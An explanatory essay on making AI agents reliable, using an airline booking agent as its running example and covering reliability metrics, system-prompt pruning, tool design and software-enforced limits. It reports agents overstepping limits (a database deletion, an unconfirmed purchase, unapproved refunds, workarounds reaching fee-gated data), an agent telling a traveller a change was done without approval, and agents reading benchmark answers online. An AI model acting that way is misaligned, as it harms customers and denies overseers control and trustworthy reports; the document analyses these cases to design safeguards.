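The first agent is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help staff choose which runs to review. The second is less well calibrated, but staff would find all 30 failures by reviewing every run with confidence below 50%. In the Princeton tests, agents rated their confidence after finishing the task, when an airline agent would already have charged the card. The tests didn't measure whether agents could rate it as well before the payment, which would be more useful for the airline to know.

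Safety here means only that the agent keeps to its rules and does limited damage when it breaks them. The score is 1 minus the share of runs with a violation times the average severity of those violations, where a minor one counts 0.25, a moderate one 0.5 and a severe one 1. An agent that breaks a rule in 2% of runs, always in minor ways, scores 0.995, but with 1,000 requests a day that means 20 runs with a violation daily. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall reliability score because an average can hide a rare disaster. The overall score is the mean of the other three dimensions, using the Brier score for predictability.

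### What the Princeton tests found

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid 2026. They used 165 research questions from GAIA and 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, leaving out 24 in which other researchers had found errors. Each model attempted each task five times, at a temperature of zero (the setting that minimises random variation) where the provider allowed it. In further runs, the team paraphrased each instruction in five ways, altered data formats or made tools fail. A language model judged whether the agents had broken any rules.

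Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Agents tended to choose the same types of action from run to run but in a different order. Most handled tool failures well, but some lost accuracy when the instructions were reworded. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it got worse in some of the newest models. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can solve a task in more ways. The most common violation on τ-bench was an incorrect charge or refund.

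In late November 2026 Princeton's tracker listed accuracies from 16.7% to 80.0% and overall reliability scores from 0.69 to 0.87. These are the agents with the highest and lowest reliability:

| | Accuracy | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 74.6% | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Lowest | 16.7% | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.92 | 0.69 |

The different scales of accuracy and reliability weaken the claim that reliability lags behind. Much of the reliability score can vary only a little, since nearly every agent is close to the maximum for robustness and even random outcomes earn some credit for consistency. The six most accurate agents on the tracker are also the six most reliable. Most of the gap in the table comes from predictability, and the Brier score depends partly on accuracy. An agent that always said it was 90% sure would score 0.83 if it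 succeeded 80% of the time and 0.32 if it succeeded 16.7% of the time, though its confidence would not help identify which tasks it would fail in either case.

The separate metrics are better evidence that more capable agents aren't necessarily more reliable. No agent scored above 0.75 for discrimination, and the most accurate agent on the tracker scored 0.54, which means its confidence distinguished its successes from its failures barely better than chance. Outcome consistency ranged from 0.55 to 0.87. The results cover only two benchmarks with one scaffold each, and Princeton corrected the GAIA runs after finding that agents could access the answers, in some cases by visiting websites that host them.

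### Is reliability just capability?

Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfect agent would be perfectly consistent, but point out that current agents are far from perfect. At a success rate of 70%, pass^8 can lie anywhere from 5.8% to 70%, depending on how the failures are spread over the tasks. At 99%, it must lie between 92% and 99%. So the gap between agents like A and B shrinks as accuracy rises, but it is still very wide at the rates in the Thinkingbox table. High accuracy on a fixed set of tasks also doesn't guarantee that the agent will cope with a customer who words a request differently.

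### Does the route matter?

An airline may have no reason to care whether two runs took different steps if both end with the same flight and the same charge. Microsoft advises against scoring the order of tool calls, since that would fail an agent for reading the support ticket first or for repeating a lookup after an error. Rabanser and colleagues argue that variation in the steps makes an agent harder to audit. But they accept that an agent with several ways to solve a task may cope better with obstacles, and they let users drop the metrics that score this variation.

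Their own example of a harmful shortcut at least partly supports Microsoft's position. An airline agent changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check because the caller has volunteered the booking reference. The caller was the passenger, so no harm was done, but someone who guessed a reference could change another passenger's booking the same way. The steps the agent takes clearly matter here, but a consistency score wouldn't reveal the problem, because an agent that skipped the check every time would score 1. A test for that particular rule would reveal it. The airline should therefore test the few steps that must happen, such as the identity check and the customer's consent before a charge, and use the trajectory scores only to look for odd behaviour.

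### Can an agent be consistently wrong?

The formula for outcome consistency rewards consistent failure as much as consistent success, so an agent that fails every run of every task scores 1. The least accurate agent on Princeton's tracker, at 16.7% accuracy, has the fifth-highest outcome consistency of the 15 agents. A consistency score therefore means little unless accuracy is reported with it. Pass^k avoids this problem because it counts only successes.

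Microsoft's *The check that catches agent failures can also train them* describes a traveller who wanted to switch a $1,450 hotel booking from a suite to a deluxe room, which needed a manager's approval under company policy. In 15 of 20 attempts, the agent, Qwen3.8-27B, made the change without approval, refunded money and told the traveller it was done. Running the agent several times and taking the majority answer would make this worse, because the majority is wrong. But a mistake this frequent is hard to miss in testing, and the company can use software to block unapproved changes. A mistake that happens in one run out of 200 would probably get past a test of 20 runs and reach customers.

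### How much reliability a task needs

For Rabanser and colleagues, how reliable an agent must be depends on whether a person reviews its work. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be useful as a coding assistant, because a programmer reads its output, but they consider it unacceptable as an autonomous system.

The success rate an agent needs also depends on how much a failure costs. Suppose a request costs the airline $6 when staff handle it and $0.50 when the agent does, and a wrong charge costs $150 to put right. With a failure rate $f$, the agent is cheaper only if 0.50 + 150$f$ is less than 6, which requires a success rate above 96.3%. If the agent only answers questions about baggage, with the same handling costs, and a wrong answer costs $20, a success rate above 72.5% is enough. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time would therefore save money on baggage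 questions but lose money on requests where a failure means a wrong charge.

Some failures do far more harm than the average one. Rabanser and colleagues cite the case of Air Canada, whose chatbot told a customer he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline refused to pay and argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, but a tribunal held the airline responsible and ordered it to pay damages. Such cases are one reason to set limits for particular kinds of failure as well as for the overall failure rate. An airline that handles 1,000 requests a day and will tolerate one wrong charge a week needs an error rate below 1 in 7,000. The best model on Thinkingbox fails about one run in three, so the airline can't expect to meet that limit by choosing a better model.

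## How much an agent's instructions should specify

The airline can also try to make its agent more reliable by rewriting the system prompt, which usually means adding to it. If the agent waives a fee it should have charged, someone adds a rule about fees. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) cites a survey of 99 practitioners in which 78% of developers had changed their rules to correct an agent's errors, most often by adding prohibitions. It also cites a study of 1,867 code repositories, whose instruction files grew by an average of 226% over their lifetimes.

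In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both advised developers to cut such prompts back by deleting outdated rules. They argue that many rules work around a weakness of one particular model. When newer models no longer have that weakness, a leftover rule can conflict with other instructions or keep the model from finding a better solution.

### The evidence for shorter prompts

In July 2026 Anthropic reported that it had removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, with "no measurable loss" on its coding evaluations. One of the rules it replaced was the limit on code comments described earlier, "one short line max", which it had accepted because older models wrote many bad comments without it. Anthropic now asks the agent to match the surrounding code's "comment density, naming, and idiom".

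Suppose the agent adds a function to a physics library in which every function starts with ten lines explaining its units. The old rule allows the new function one line of comments at most, while the new rule leads to about ten. In a script without comments, both rules lead to none. The new rule doesn't help in an empty project, which has no nearby code to follow, and in a project with bad comments the agent may imitate them. It also requires the model to judge the style of the nearby code, which an older model might do badly.

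Anthropic doesn't name its evaluations or give any scores, so it is unclear how large a loss they could have detected. With 500 runs per prompt and a success rate of about 80%, the difference between the prompts would have a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. Average success is also a poor test of rules that Anthropic wrote to prevent worst cases, such as deleting files. An agent that wrongly deletes a file once in 1,000 runs has a 61% chance of completing 500 runs without doing so. Anthropic also moved its instructions on code review and verification into skills, so the instructions as a whole probably shrank by less than 80%.

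In a sample of OpenAI's internal coding runs, leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% and cut total tokens by 41–66% and costs by 33–67%. OpenAI calls these ranges directional. They are hard to interpret because OpenAI doesn't name the evaluations, give the number of runs or list what the leaner prompts left out. It is also unclear whether a 10% gain means a rise from 60% to 66% or from 60% to 70%.

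The token savings also seem too large to come from shorter prompts alone, unless the original prompts were very long. In the cost example from the first section, cutting the opening text by 80% would save only 9.5% of the input tokens over 100 steps, so OpenAI's agents probably also took fewer or shorter steps. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged*, shortened skill files by up to 54% and found that the cost per task stayed the same or rose slightly, because the skill was a small and mostly cached part of the input.

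### Do the weaknesses go away?

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi tested this directly, though on a very small scale. Over six weeks, three agent tools edited one personal repository of notes and scripts, and the owner logged their mistakes and the fixes. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then repeated five of the tasks that had gone wrong, three times with the fix and three times without it. It finished four of the tasks, and in three of those the old mistake didn't happen even without the fix.

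In the fourth, the agent created a new skill and forgot to update the number of skills in the documentation. Without the fix, an automatic check that runs before changes are saved, this mistake came back. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi argues that such errors come from the way a repository changes, so a better model doesn't remove them.

With only three runs, a mistake that happens a third of the time has a 30% chance of never appearing. Some of the original mistakes may have been rare on the older models, in which case the rules against them never fixed a real weakness. One rule may not have worked, since telling the older Sonnet 4.5 how long tasks normally take didn't stop it from overestimating.

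OpenAI's advice on persistence covers more models, but it is guidance rather than an experiment. In its 2025 guide for GPT-4.1, OpenAI told developers to remind the model to keep going until it had resolved the request. With GPT-5, too much effort could also be a problem, so OpenAI offered sample prompts to increase or limit effort, along with a setting for how much the model reasons. One prompt asks for more persistence, while another allows at most two tool calls.

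The same guide describes how the code editor Cursor softened a prompt rule that had told earlier models to "Be THOROUGH" and get the "FULL picture" before replying. GPT-5 was already thorough, and on small tasks the rule often made it search repeatedly for things it already knew. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI moved to prompts that describe the outcome and leave most of the steps to the model.

So far this fits the argument for deleting instructions, but GPT-6 Astra fits it less well. Astra asks more questions than earlier models, so OpenAI suggests making it more autonomous by telling it to "persist until the user's intended goal is complete", which is close to the old GPT-4.1 reminder. OpenAI's guide also has sample text to make Astra use fewer lists, delegate more to subagents and write fewer tests for small changes.

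An agent's tendency to ask questions is a default behavior, not a gap in ability. It may suit an airline that handles other people's money but annoy a programmer who has left the agent to work unattended. Gaps in ability tend to close as models improve, but defaults can shift in either direction with each release. A new model may therefore need different corrections, though not always fewer.

Models also break rules more often when the rules go against their defaults. *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on coding tasks with 25 to 35 rules each, and identified which rules opposed the models' defaults partly by rerunning tasks without the rules. Claude Opus 4.7, the best of the 12, followed 85.9% of all rules but 78.6% of those that opposed the default. Those rules made up about half of the total, so it must have followed about 94% of the others. A model can score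 well on a rule that matches its default even if deleting the rule would change nothing.

### What leftover rules cost

In *Arbiter*, Mason (2026) examined a 1,490-line version of the Claude Code prompt from before Anthropic's cuts and found four direct contradictions. A general section told the model to use the to-do list tool "ALWAYS", while the instructions for saving and submitting code told it "NEVER" to do so. Mason also found 13 cases in which the prompt repeated a constraint with slight differences. Mason analyzed the prompt's text, not the agent's behavior, so the findings don't show how often these problems caused errors. A model may well read the "NEVER" as an exception for one kind of task.

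OpenAI's GPT-5 guide gives an example of conflicting instructions for an assistant that schedules patients. One rule forbids booking an appointment without the patient's recorded consent, and another tells the assistant to assign urgent patients a slot without contacting them. OpenAI says such conflicts can hurt GPT-5 more than other models because GPT-5 spends reasoning tokens trying to reconcile the rules instead of picking one at random, but it gives no figures. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi cites an experiment with 1,650 sessions that found no statistically significant effect of conflicting instructions or file length on how well agents followed instructions.

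The evidence about outdated rules is much better. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) tested agents on 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file specified one convention and all the existing code used another. Claude Code, running Sonnet 5.5, and Codex, running GPT-6 Sol, had to add a feature to each project. The agents followed the file in 90.1% of their choices and the code in 4.2%. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but still mostly followed the file. Codex rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

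These agents noticed the problem but didn't let their own judgement override a written instruction. This supports deleting old rules, since a capable model won't necessarily ignore them. But Xu and Wu tested a different remedy, adding a sentence that told the agents to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" when the documentation disagreed, and to report each inconsistency. The share of choices that followed the code rose to 91.4%, and the tests passed in all 160 runs. The sentence would do harm in a project where the file is right and the code is old, such as one halfway through a planned change of convention. The experiment didn't cover that case.

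A redundant rule can also waste money without causing errors. *Unhobbling agent harnesses* (Martin, 2026), a post on Anthropic's developer blog, describes a toy test with 44 support tickets. An instruction to look up each order again after a refund or escalation raised the cost per ticket from 1.59 to 1.95 cents but didn't improve performance. Martin recommends removing such instructions for models that check their own work.

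This would be a bad reason for the airline to delete a check. At the previous section's figure of $150 to correct a wrong charge, an extra 0.36 cents per request pays for itself if it prevents one wrong charge in about 41,700 requests. A test of 44 tickets can't detect an effect that small. Even an error that occurs in 1% of tickets has only a 36% chance of appearing in the test.

### Many rules at once

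Rules can also interfere with each other even when they don't conflict. In Eliav (2026), *Prompt Design at Scale*, five models wrote short essays under 10 to 160 rules that a program could check, such as words to include or avoid. Claude Sonnet 5 obeyed every rule in 94% of essays with 10 rules, 24% of those with 40 and none of those with 80. The other models also had almost no perfect essays at 80 rules, and no choice of format prevented this.

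If rules fail independently, the formula $p^N$ from the section on run length applies here too, with $N$ as the number of rules instead of steps. A 94% success rate with 10 rules then means that the model follows each one 99.4% of the time. At that rate it should satisfy all 40 rules in 77% of essays. The actual 24% corresponds to 96.5% per rule, so adding rules seems to make the model worse at following each of them. In a more extreme case from an older study, *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), Gemini 1.5 Pro kept to a limit on characters per line 99% of the time when that was the only instruction, but only 20% of the time when there were five others.

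Testing with essays probably exaggerates the problem for agents, because every rule applies to every essay and dozens of required words are awkward to fit into a short text. In the airline's prompt, by contrast, a rule about travelling with pets matters only when a customer has one. The result is still a reason to load that rule when a customer mentions a pet, rather than include it in every context.

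The advice and the evidence also differ on repetition. OpenAI recommends stating each instruction once. *Instruction Capacity* (2026), an overview of research on instruction-following, reports that when a prompt has many requirements, repeating an instruction at the end often restores compliance to 90–100%. Anthropic says that its earlier models sometimes needed repetition and that it could delete the repeats for newer ones, so whether repetition helps may depend on the model.

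### Instruction files in code repositories

The written instructions that researchers have tested most thoroughly are AGENTS.md files, which agents read from a code repository at the start of a session. More than 60,000 public repositories have one. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents on 138 tasks from repositories whose developers had written such files, and on 300 tasks from more popular repositories without them. It compared runs with no file, a model-generated file and, where one existed, the developers' own file.

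The developers' files raised success by an average of 2.4%, which could easily be chance (p = 0.21). Generated files lowered it slightly, which could also be chance, and raised costs by 20–23%. The agents did follow the instructions. When the file mentioned the package tool uv, they used it 1.6 times per task, compared with fewer than 0.01 times otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, which explains the higher cost. Overviews of the repository, which many developers include, didn't help agents reach the relevant files in fewer steps.

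*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) found much the same in 288 runs on 17 tasks. Claude Code passed 53.3% of its runs without the file and 55.6% with it, while Codex passed 58.8% without it and 56.9% with it. With so few tasks, the experiment had a more than 40% chance of missing even a 30-point effect. Khatri's analysis of the near misses is more informative. It attributes most of them to bugs or poor design choices that no fact about the repository would have prevented.

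One line in one file, a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes, did seem to matter. With the warning in its system prompt, Claude Code ran the full suite 2.4 times per run instead of 3.7 and finished 23% sooner. This comes from only five tasks, and Khatri found it after the fact, but it makes sense, because the agent had to run the tests to learn how slow they were, while it could learn the repository's layout by looking.

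These studies measure success by whether the code passes tests, but a team may write an AGENTS.md for other reasons. A rule about naming or comments can be worth having even if no test checks it. So the results are evidence against using such files to make agents more capable, but they don't show whether the files make the code more acceptable to the team.

Polandra, Higo and Kula (2026), in *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation*, had two models rebuild five tiny Python libraries from an instruction file alone, testing all 31 combinations of five kinds of content. Including all five kinds didn't reliably help. Descriptions of functions gave Gemma 4 its highest rate of partly correct libraries, while step-by-step instructions gave the stronger GPT-5.4 its highest rate of fully correct ones. The task was unusual because the agent couldn't look at any existing code,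 but the GPT-5.4 result is a reason to doubt that step-by-step instructions help only weak models.

### How many steps to prescribe

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Harnesses for Inference-Time Alignment over Execution Trajectories*, offer a theory of when procedures help. Suppose the prompt prescribes the first $m$ steps and leaves the rest to the agent. Each prescribed step makes the remaining task easier, but it is also one more thing that can go wrong, for instance because the step doesn't suit this case. In simplified form, if each prescribed step succeeds with probability $q$ and the agent then finishes alone with probability $r_m$, the run succeeds with probability

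$$q^m r_m.$$

Another step is worth prescribing only if it raises $r_m$ by a factor greater than $1/q$. The table uses invented values of $r_m$ and sets $q$ to 97%.

| Steps prescribed | Weaker model finishes the rest | Whole run | Stronger model finishes the rest | Whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 85% | 85% |
| 1 | 75% | 73% | 90% | 87% |
| 2 | 85% | 80% | 91% | 86% |
| 3 | 90% | 82% | 92% | 84% |
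| 4 | 92% | 81% | 93% | 82% |

The weaker model does best with three prescribed steps and the stronger one with a single step. An airline that kept the three-step prompt after upgrading would still see an improvement from 82% to 84%, so it might never notice that the single-step prompt would have reached 87%.

The experiments on real tasks give this theory only modest support. Wang and colleagues had one model write plans of one to ten steps for 32 command-line tasks and another model, GLM-5, carry them out. The pass rate was highest with six steps. But they ran each task only once at each plan length, so a pass rate near 50% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, and the true peak could easily be at a different length. They also didn't test the model without a plan.

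A second experiment varied the guidance instead of the steps. A model had to describe charts from incomplete text data, with up to ten extra rules. Adding general demands for analysis raised the share of answers with unsupported claims from 20% to nearly 90%. When the rules instead told the model to respect the limits of the data, the share stayed near 35%. Each percentage is based on about 18 answers, so the smaller differences mean little, but the rise to 90% is too large to be noise. This suggests that telling the airline's agent to "always give the customer a complete answer" could lead it to invent a fee that its tools didn't return.

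The evidence for prescribing only the opening steps on a real task comes from one case. An agent given a full ten-step plan kept revising its intermediate decisions and never finished, but it completed the task when given only the first three steps.

### What survives a change of model

Whether to keep an instruction when the model changes depends on its purpose. An invariant must hold in every run. A decision rule specifies how the agent should choose based on the facts of the case. An example shows a sample of the behaviour, and a procedure fixes the order of the steps.

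| Kind | For the airline | What can make it obsolete | When the model changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | Leave refunds to staff | A new law or company policy | Keep |
| Decision rule | Charge the fee that the fare rules give for this ticket | A new policy, or different defaults in the model | Keep the criterion and retest the wording |
| Example | A sample reply to a customer whose ticket allows no changes | A model that copies it too closely | Keep if it sets a required format or fixes a measured fault |
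| Procedure | Look up the booking, then the rules, then the fee | A model that finds a better route | Test the agent without it |

Invariants exist for reasons outside the model, so they are still needed when the model improves. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi cites a study of coding agents in which explicit prohibitions were the only rules that improved performance on their own. But keeping an invariant in the instructions doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it. In *Harness-IF*, even the best model broke about a fifth of the rules that opposed its defaults.

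Most decision rules also stay in the instructions, because they express preferences that even a very capable model couldn't work out for itself. For example, an agent has to be told that the airline accepts advance consent for charges up to $100. But some decision rules only correct a model's default behavior, like the instruction to try the tools before asking the customer. One model may not need that instruction, while the next may need it worded more strongly.

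The advice on examples is less settled. Anthropic says, without giving measurements, that examples of tool use confine its newest models to a narrow range of solutions, and it recommends designing clearer tool parameters instead. OpenAI recommends keeping examples that encode a product requirement or correct a measured gap. That seems safer for an airline whose lawyers have approved the wording of a refusal.

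Procedures are the instructions there is least reason to keep, but some instructions that look like procedures are actually requirements. For example, the agent must check that the new flight has seats before taking payment, and check whether a payment went through before retrying it. The airline could safely try letting the agent look up the booking and the fare rules in either order, because the fee is the same.

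Plain facts, such as the fare for a pet or the length of a test suite, don't belong to any of these kinds. They go out of date when the airline or the project changes, regardless of the model, so the airline should review them when it changes its fares as well as when it changes its model.

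## Tools, permissions and limits enforced by software

The choice of tools limits an agent more firmly than its instructions do. The airline's prompt tells the agent to leave refunds to staff, but even the best models break some of their instructions, so an agent that has a refund tool may use it anyway. Without that tool, the agent can't issue a refund.

### What a tool definition does

A good tool definition gives the tool's name, purpose and arguments, and describes the result and possible errors. The model uses this information to decide when to call the tool and what arguments to pass, so the definition works as an instruction. It also becomes an enforced limit wherever code checks the model's calls against it. For example, if the number of passengers must be a whole number from 1 to 9, the scaffold can reject a call that passes "both" before the tool runs.

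OpenAI's *o3/o4-mini Function Calling Guide* has a sample description for a tool that creates files, with instructions to check first that the folder exists and not to overwrite existing files. A model can ignore both instructions. But if the tool's code returns an error whenever the file already exists, the model can't overwrite it with that tool and can see why from the error.

According to Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*, the most common failures are choosing the wrong tool and passing the wrong arguments, especially when tools have similar names. Types catch only some of these mistakes. For example, a date field declared as text accepts both "2026-12-11" and "11/12", and the second could be a date in November or December. In Anthropic's internal tests in 2025, adding sample calls to the tool definitions raised accuracy on complex arguments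 from 72% to 90%. Anthropic later advised that examples confine its newest models, which suggests trying to make the arguments clearer before adding examples.

What a tool returns matters too. If a tool that changes flights returns only "OK", the model has to assume what happened, and that assumption stays in the context. If the tool returns the new flight and the amount charged, the model can copy both into its last message.

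### One poor tool and its replacement

Suppose the first version of the airline agent makes all its changes through one tool:

```text
update_booking(command)
  Updates a booking. The command is free text. Returns OK or ERROR.
```

The model might send "move K7QX2M to the 18:40 and charge the change fee". Another program then has to determine the day, fee and passengers. If the charge succeeds but the move fails, the tool returns only ERROR, and the model can't determine which step succeeded.

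The airline could replace this tool with three narrow ones:

```text
get_booking(booking_code)
  Returns: passengers, fare class, current flight.

quote_change(booking_code, new_date, new_departure)
  Date as YYYY-MM-DD, time as 24-hour local time. Changes nothing.
  Holds the seats for ten minutes.
  Returns: quote_id, flight number, total in US dollars.
  Errors:
    NOT_FOUND      Ask the customer for the booking code again.
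    FLIGHT_FULL    Offer the flights listed in this message.
    NOT_PERMITTED  This ticket allows no changes. Tell the customer.

confirm_change(quote_id)
  Charges the card and moves all passengers, or does neither.
  Returns: receipt number, new flight, amount charged.
  Errors:
    QUOTE_EXPIRED    Request a new quote.
    BOOKING_CHANGED  Read the booking again, then request a new quote.
    OUTCOME_UNKNOWN  Call again with the same quote_id.
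```

The airline's code now reads the fare rules, works out the total, and reverses the charge if the move fails afterwards. The scaffold adds the logged-in customer's identity to every call, so a mistyped booking code can't open a stranger's booking. BOOKING_CHANGED is a version of what Anthropic calls a staleness check, which stops an agent from overwriting something that has changed since the agent last read it. Here it applies when the other passenger has just phoned the airline and changed the same booking.

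| Mistake | With the free-text tool | With the narrow tools |
|---|---|---|
| Charging the wrong fee | Possible | Impossible, because the model supplies no amount |
| Changing a basic economy ticket | Possible | Impossible, because the code issues no quote |
| Paying for a full flight | Possible | Impossible, because the quote holds the seats |
| Mistyping the booking code | May change another booking | Recoverable: the agent asks again |
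| Waiting too long for the customer's answer | Fee or seats may have changed | Recoverable: the agent gets a new quote |
| Choosing the wrong one of the customer's own bookings | Possible | Still possible |

"Impossible" is accurate only if the airline's code is correct. A wrong fee in the code would affect every customer with that type of ticket, but a few tests should find it because the code makes the same mistake every time.

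The run also drops from six steps to four. The agent looks up the booking, gets a quote, confirms it and writes its message. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the run's success rate rises from 94.1% to 96.1%, and a larger share of the remaining failures cost nobody any money.

These tools are less flexible than the free-text tool. They can't split the booking if one passenger wants to stay on the 9:10, so the agent has to hand the customer to staff. The free-text tool might have been able to split it. The airline can count these handovers and build another tool if one kind becomes common.

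### A shell or dedicated tools

A coding agent usually has the opposite kind of tool, a shell, which runs any command that the model types. A shell is very flexible, and models know shells well from their training. In late 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet used only a shell and a text editor to solve 49% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. Anthropic reported that this was the best result at the time.

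The drawback is that the scaffold receives only a string of text, so simple software cannot easily distinguish a command that lists files from one that deletes them. With a dedicated tool, the scaffold knows which action the model has requested and with what arguments, so it can log the call, show it to a user or hold it for approval. Anthropic suggests using reversibility to decide which actions should have a dedicated tool. Claude Code also has a mode in which a second Claude reads each shell command and judges whether it is safe. Anthropic recommends this mode only for tasks where the user trusts the general direction, which seems right because the second model can also be wrong.

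Many agents need both a shell and dedicated tools. A designer can let the agent work freely in a sandboxed shell and route the few consequential actions through dedicated tools. This works only if the shell can't perform those actions too. If the airline stores the payment service's password where the shell can read it, the agent can charge a card without going through `confirm_change` and the limits it enforces.

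### Tools loaded on demand

The airline's three tools take up little context, but a company agent connected to many services can have hundreds of tools. In one example from Anthropic, the definitions of 58 tools from five services use about 55,000 tokens before the user has written anything. The scaffold can avoid most of this by first giving the model only a search tool and a few common tools, then adding other definitions when the model searches for them. In a similar setup, this reduced the starting context from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700. OpenAI's *Using tools* describes an equivalent feature.

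In Anthropic's tests with large tool libraries, tool search raised Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 49% to 74% and Opus 4.5's from 79.5% to 88.1%. The newer model gained far fewer points, but tool search removed a similar share of its errors (42%, compared with 49% for Opus 4). So the problem of too many tools probably shrinks but doesn't disappear as models improve. Anthropic sees less benefit for agents that have fewer than ten tools or use all their tools in every session.

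Loading a tool on demand doesn't restrict access to it. An agent that searches for "refund" will find the refund tool if the library contains one. An airline that doesn't want its agent to issue refunds has to leave the tool out of the library or have the code behind it reject the agent's calls.

### Code that calls tools

Normally the full result of every tool call enters the context. With programmatic tool calling, the model writes a short program that calls the tools, and only the program's output enters the context. For example, if a storm cancels a flight with 110 bookings, the program can look up all of them and return only the four with a child travelling alone, so the agent doesn't have to read 110 records.

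This can help a lot in web research, where most of what an agent retrieves is irrelevant. Anthropic reports that letting Claude Opus 4.6 filter its own tool outputs raised its accuracy on BrowseComp, a web-search test, from 45.3% to 61.6%. But the benefit depends heavily on the task. According to Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling*, the technique cut input tokens by about 38% on a project-management test with 75 tools but left accuracy unchanged. On τ²-bench, whose customer-service tasks are the closest to the airline's, scores didn't change and costs rose by about 8%. Agents on that test make one or two calls at a time and need to think about each result, so a program has little to combine.

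Filtering can also discard something important, because the model writes the program before it sees the data. If one passenger's record contains a note about medical oxygen and the program prints only names and ages, the note never reaches the model.

OpenAI prefers direct calls when one call is enough, the results are already small, each result may change the next decision, an action needs approval, or the final answer has to preserve citations or original files. Moving two passengers to the 18:40 flight meets at least three of these conditions. For the cancelled flight, the agent could sort the bookings with a program and then rebook the passengers through direct calls. OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* recommends a similar division and makes direct calls the default for anything that changes data.

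Developers can mark a tool as callable only directly or only from a program. Anthropic's version of this setting guides Claude but doesn't enforce the restriction, so the scaffold still has to reject calls made the wrong way. Anthropic's strict mode for tool arguments also doesn't work with programmatic calls. OpenAI advises that the application check the arguments and permissions of each call, even one from a program that OpenAI hosts.

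### Repeating a payment

When a request to read a booking times out, the agent can safely send it again. Retrying a payment is risky because the agent can't tell whether the charge failed or only the reply was lost. Suppose an airline takes 1,000 payments a day, 1% of them time out, and half of those had already gone through. An agent that always retries will double-charge five customers a day. If each error costs $150 to fix, that comes to $750 a day.

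Anthropic says that if a tool called from a program doesn't return a result within about four minutes, the program receives a timeout error and Claude typically repeats the call. The airline's original prompt told the agent to check, before retrying, whether the payment had gone through. That helps, but a slow payment may not appear in the records yet. The agent would then find nothing, retry, and charge the customer twice, even though it had followed the instruction.

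An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Setting a booking to the 18:40 flight is idempotent, but charging $90 is not. An idempotency key, a unique code that the caller attaches to the request, can make the charge idempotent. The payment service stores the key with the outcome. If a second request arrives with the same key, the service returns the stored outcome without charging again. OpenAI advises making tool calls idempotent where possible.

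The key works only if the retry reuses it. Ordinary software resends an identical request, but a model writes the request again and may change it. After a timeout on a $90 charge, it could treat the amount as the problem and send two charges of $45, one for each passenger. If the model chooses the key, or the scaffold computes it from the arguments, both new requests get new keys, and the customer pays $180 if the original charge went through.

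So the key should come from something the model can't rewrite. In the redesigned tools, the scaffold uses the quote number as the key, and `confirm_change` takes no other argument. The model could still accidentally bypass this by requesting a new quote after the timeout. The booking system should therefore not issue a new quote for a booking while a payment on it is unresolved. A key based on the booking code alone would block a legitimate second charge if the customer changed flights again the next day.

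The order of actions also matters if something interrupts a run. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that sometimes charges a card before checking the stock and sometimes after. If it charges first and is interrupted before the check, the customer may have paid for something that is out of stock. With separate tools the model can choose either order, whereas `confirm_change` fixes the order in code.

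### What to ask for and what to enforce

In July 2025, a Replit coding assistant deleted an entire live production database, even though, as Rabanser and colleagues note, its instructions explicitly forbade such changes. Clearer wording would probably not have helped much. If an agent's database account can read live data but not delete it, the agent can't do this kind of damage, however badly it misjudges the situation.

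A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs for delivery, and it bought some for $31.43 without the user confirmation that OpenAI's safeguard required. If a safeguard relies on the model to recognise a purchase and ask for confirmation, it is still only an instruction. It becomes an approval gate when the payment code won't run until the customer has pressed a button.

A rule belongs in code if software can test its condition and a single breach would do serious harm. The airline's ban on refunds is such a rule, as is any limit on the size of a charge. Software can't easily test whether "could we do the 18:40?" is a request or a question, so the prompt has to cover such cases, and an approval step before payment catches some of the misreadings. Approval steps take up the customer's time, and people who see too many may start approving without reading, so the airline should use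 them only for actions that are hard to undo.

The argument for deleting instructions as models improve doesn't apply to these limits. Similarly, Shaket (2026) writes in *Agent harness engineering* that capabilities move from the harness into the model, while infrastructure needs to enforce permissions, sandboxing and policy. A more capable model makes fewer mistakes, but it also finds more ways to finish a task, including some the designer didn't intend.

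Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes actions by Claude models on real websites, which included submitting a sensitive form, reaching data that normally required a token or a fee, and working around the limits of a tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that the report gives neither the number of incidents nor the number of transcripts reviewed, so outsiders cannot calculate how often such incidents happen.

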